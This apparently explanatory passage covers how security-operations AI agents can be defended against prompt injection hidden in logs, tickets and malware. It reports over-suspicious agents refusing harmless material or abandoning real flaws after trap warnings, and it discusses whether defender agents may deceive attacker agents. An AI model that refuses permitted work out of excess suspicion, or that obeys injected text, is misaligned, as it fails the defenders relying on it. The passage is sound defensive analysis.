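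These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. David C expects models to keep failing at this. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He therefore wants to enforce the rule by limiting the model's permissions, and borrows a simple version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

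Taken literally, this would stop a triage agent from closing any alert that quotes a web request, since an anonymous visitor can't close alerts. In a more workable version, the agent recommends closing the alert and something else decides whether to, using evidence the visitor didn't write.

### A refusal or failure never means "clean"

A scanning system needs at least three possible results: malicious, benign and no verdict. A file with no verdict should stay blocked until another tool or a person has examined it.

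The rule should also cover partial readings. ESET warns that software may cut off or only partly read files with an unusual structure. If a model reads only the first tenth of a file and labels the file benign, the other nine tenths remain unchecked. The harness should therefore record how much of each file the model received, which ordinary software can do reliably. Large files also need extra care because the models in Cloudflare's experiment missed most of the largest malicious scripts.

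When a model refuses, the SOC can switch to one that runs on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, or use a hosted model through vetted access. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 7 August 2026, about three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion it had suffered, lists two access tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and recommends Blue for most defensive work.

Approved access should reduce refusals caused by exploit code in the evidence. It would presumably do less against GuardBreaker, because approval for security work doesn't relax a model's rules about nuclear weapons. The same text may also stop a second model, so the fallbacks should include a sandbox or another tool that isn't a language model.

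### Important conclusions need a source the attacker could not write

Pandey and Bhujang describe security logs as "records of adversarial interaction". A log entry is good evidence that someone sent certain words, but no evidence that the words are true.

Suppose an entry contains a note saying the security team approved a suspicious-looking scan. The agent should look for the approval in a record that only the security team can change, rather than judge whether the note sounds genuine. If the approval is there, with the right dates and addresses, the agent doesn't need the note. If it isn't, the note is a reason to suspect the sender.

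The agent also has to know who can write to each part of that record. In many companies any employee can file a ticket, as Costello's low-privilege account did at ServiceNow, so a ticket's description is weak evidence. A field that only a manager can fill in is better evidence. An intruder with administrator access might change even that, which is a reason to copy important records to a separate system that account can't alter.

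Agreement between agents that all read the same text doesn't count as independent support.

A SOC can't check every statement in every alert this way. It makes sense to start with conclusions that end an inquiry, such as closing an alert or clearing a file, because nobody is likely to revisit them. An agent needs less support to conclude that something deserves a closer look. When no trustworthy source exists, the agent should report that it doesn't know.

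### Irreversible actions need an independent check

OpenAI wants its models to prefer actions they can easily reverse. Before an irreversible action, a model might back up the current state or do a dry run. In a SOC this usually means quarantining a file instead of deleting it, or suspending an account instead of removing it.

When only an irreversible action will work, the check on it must not depend on the text that persuaded the agent to take it. Nguyen's trusted fields and Addington's list of protected machines meet this standard, but a second model that reads the same log does not. Review by a person who sees only the agent's summary also falls short, because the summary may repeat the attacker's story. The person needs to see the original records and know which parts an outsider could have written.

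An action can be easy to undo and still do lasting harm. An analyst can reconnect an isolated server in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm if a hospital spent an hour without its patient records. How much a defender agent checks before acting should therefore depend on how much damage the action would do before anyone noticed a mistake.

### What finding an injection tells the defender

Text that tries to manipulate a security model is evidence about the sample that contains it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent samples contain similar text.

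Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1% of the samples a company scans are malicious, and that such text appears in 5% of malicious samples and 0.05% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 samples, 1,000 are malicious and 50 of those contain the text. The other 99,000 are benign, and about 50 of those contain it too. A sample with the text therefore has about an even chance of being malicious:

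(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.50

The probability has risen from 1% to 50%, which easily justifies a closer look but not a verdict. Finding no such text barely changes the probability, which falls from 1% to 0.95%.

The answer is sensitive to the invented numbers:

| Change to the example | Probability that a flagged sample is malicious |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.5% of benign samples contain the text | 9% |
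| 20% of all samples are malicious | 96% |
| The detector also flags 1% of samples without the text | 5% |

A SOC would have to estimate these rates from its own samples, and they would differ by type of file. Text addressed to an AI agent is rare in invoices but common in software projects, many of which now include instruction files for coding agents. Programs that use language models often contain their own prompts. Security researchers keep samples of attacks for testing, and articles quote them. The text might also be the company's own context bomb, or a protest like the one in jqwik. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which is dishonest but doesn't make the CV malware.

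Text is stronger evidence of an attack when it is specific to the defender's task. An innocent developer may well tell a coding agent how to run a project's tests, but has little reason to tell a malware scanner what verdict to reach.

Hostile text is also evidence against whoever wrote it, who may have no connection to the file or machine where it appears. Hostile text in a web server's log is a reason to suspect the visitor, not the server, and in a pull request it is a reason to suspect the contributor before the project.

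David C also suggests investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right and the defender may notice the attack before it works. He warns against relying on a list of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. A list like that can still produce useful leads, as long as nobody treats a file with no matches as safe.

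### Attackers can exploit too much suspicion

SentinelLABS found that the 38 fake messages in the Gaslight malware included warnings about injection vulnerabilities. An agent that stopped work at the first sign of an injection would have done what the malware's author apparently wanted.

If a defender agent automatically called every such sample malicious, anyone able to add text to a company's legitimate files or messages could get them blocked. Sending every case to a person would let attackers fill the analysts' queue.

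Experiments with attacker agents show how much suspicion can hurt an agent's performance. GPT-4o rejected nearly all harmless material after Ayzenshteyn and colleagues warned it about traps, and some agents in Tracebit's October test gave up on real flaws. There has been no comparable public test of defender agents. Suspicion helped the models in Cloudflare's experiment, but every script there was malicious or abusive, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

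A better response to an injection is to record it, raise the sample's priority and finish the analysis. The agent should base its final verdict mainly on what the program does or what the sender did. A SOC can also group alerts by sender, so that a thousand messages planted by one person take up a single place in the queue.

### Should the model read hostile text at all?

SentinelLABS advises people who build AI analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. Text that a model never reads can't fool it, however persuasive the text or weak the model. The placeholders that Pasquini and colleagues used to protect their repair agents worked this way.

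David C thinks designers should concentrate on limiting what the system can do, because some hostile text will always get through. Another reason to let a SOC's model read hostile text is that the text often contains information investigators need. Hugging Face's responders, for example, needed the intruder's commands to work out which credentials it had touched.

The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. A repair agent can usually work without seeing a visitor's exact words. An agent that investigates an intrusion usually needs them, but a model without tools can read them on its behalf, as in CaMeL. It is harder to decide how much of that model's answer to pass on. The investigating agent learns little from a one-word label, but a full paragraph gives the attacker another chance to influence it.

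### Machine speed or a person's approval

Hugging Face argues that defenders need AI to keep pace with attackers. The intruder who attacked it carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and hackerbot-claw needed only seconds to run a command at Datadog. A SOC that waits for a person to respond will often be too late. Human approval may not add much protection anyway, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous request.

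The case for waiting is that the attacker can write some of the evidence. If an agent responds within seconds, an attacker who fools it can turn the company's defences against its own machines before anyone notices. An attacker who learns what triggers a response can also trigger it repeatedly. The NCSC's technology chief thinks autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Hugging Face seems to have drawn a fairly cautious lesson from the intrusion it suffered. It announced fixes that include getting a serious alert to a responder within minutes, but did not mention letting a model respond alone.

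A SOC can resolve much of this dispute by separating analysis from action. A model that reads logs quickly and reports to a person can make mistakes, but it can't disconnect anything. Hugging Face's strongest evidence for speed was an analysis of this kind, which took hours instead of days.

As a compromise on actions, OpenAI's Model Spec calls for a user and an agent to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop. It compares this agreement to a consultant's contract, and warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions could teach people to approve everything. A SOC could let its agent end a suspicious login session or quarantine a file without asking, because a mistake would delay an honest user by only a few minutes. It could limit how many times an hour the agent does this, so that an attacker can't use it to lock out the whole company. The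 agent would still need approval from a person on call to isolate a shared server.

There is no general solution for emergencies in which only a drastic action would help and no human can be reached. A company that could lose every computer to ransomware overnight might reasonably accept that false alarms will sometimes disconnect a server, while a hospital might not.

### Whether to answer or deceive an attacker agent

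A defender agent could also talk to an attacker agent, for example by answering a phishing email or posing as an employee on a decoy system. This might waste the attacker's time and reveal its goal. Defenders have used decoys against human intruders for decades, and an intruder has no obvious right to accurate information about a network it has broken into. Tracebit's tests also show that deception can stop strong agents.

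The main practical objection is that each reply gives the attacker something to learn from and another chance to manipulate the defender's agent, as happened when Unit 42's hostile research assistant kept asking questions. The defender may also mistake a legitimate agent for an intruder, as Ghifiardi's system did, and an honest agent that received false information might act on it.

Published norms on deception differ. OpenAI says its models must avoid high-risk activities, including deception and hacking, unless their instructions explicitly authorise them. A security operations centre could presumably authorise deception on its own systems, subject to the law.

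Anthropic's standard is stricter. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This isn't an absolute rule, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, and that a model that talks to so many people can damage that trust by lying, even when a lie seems justified. "Anyone" probably includes another person's AI agent, because Anthropic wants Claude to bring the same core values to its dealings with AI systems as with people. Claude may still refuse to answer or withhold information.

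It is less clear whether this standard would stop Claude from drafting a false document for a person to plant in a decoy account. Claude would be helping someone else to deceive, but it would not itself be telling anyone that the document was true. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

So far, little evidence shows that a live conversation protects a network better than traps set in advance. AgentTrap's honeypot, which adapted its replies to the attacker, did little to protect the real target, while Tracebit's nine planted traps stopped most attacks. The tests differ too much to compare directly, and AgentTrap's main purpose was to capture credentials. Still, a SOC can get much of the benefit of deception from decoys that people set up and ordinary software runs, without its defender agent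 communicating with the intruder. Investigators who want a conversation can hold it from an isolated system, using a model that has no real secrets.
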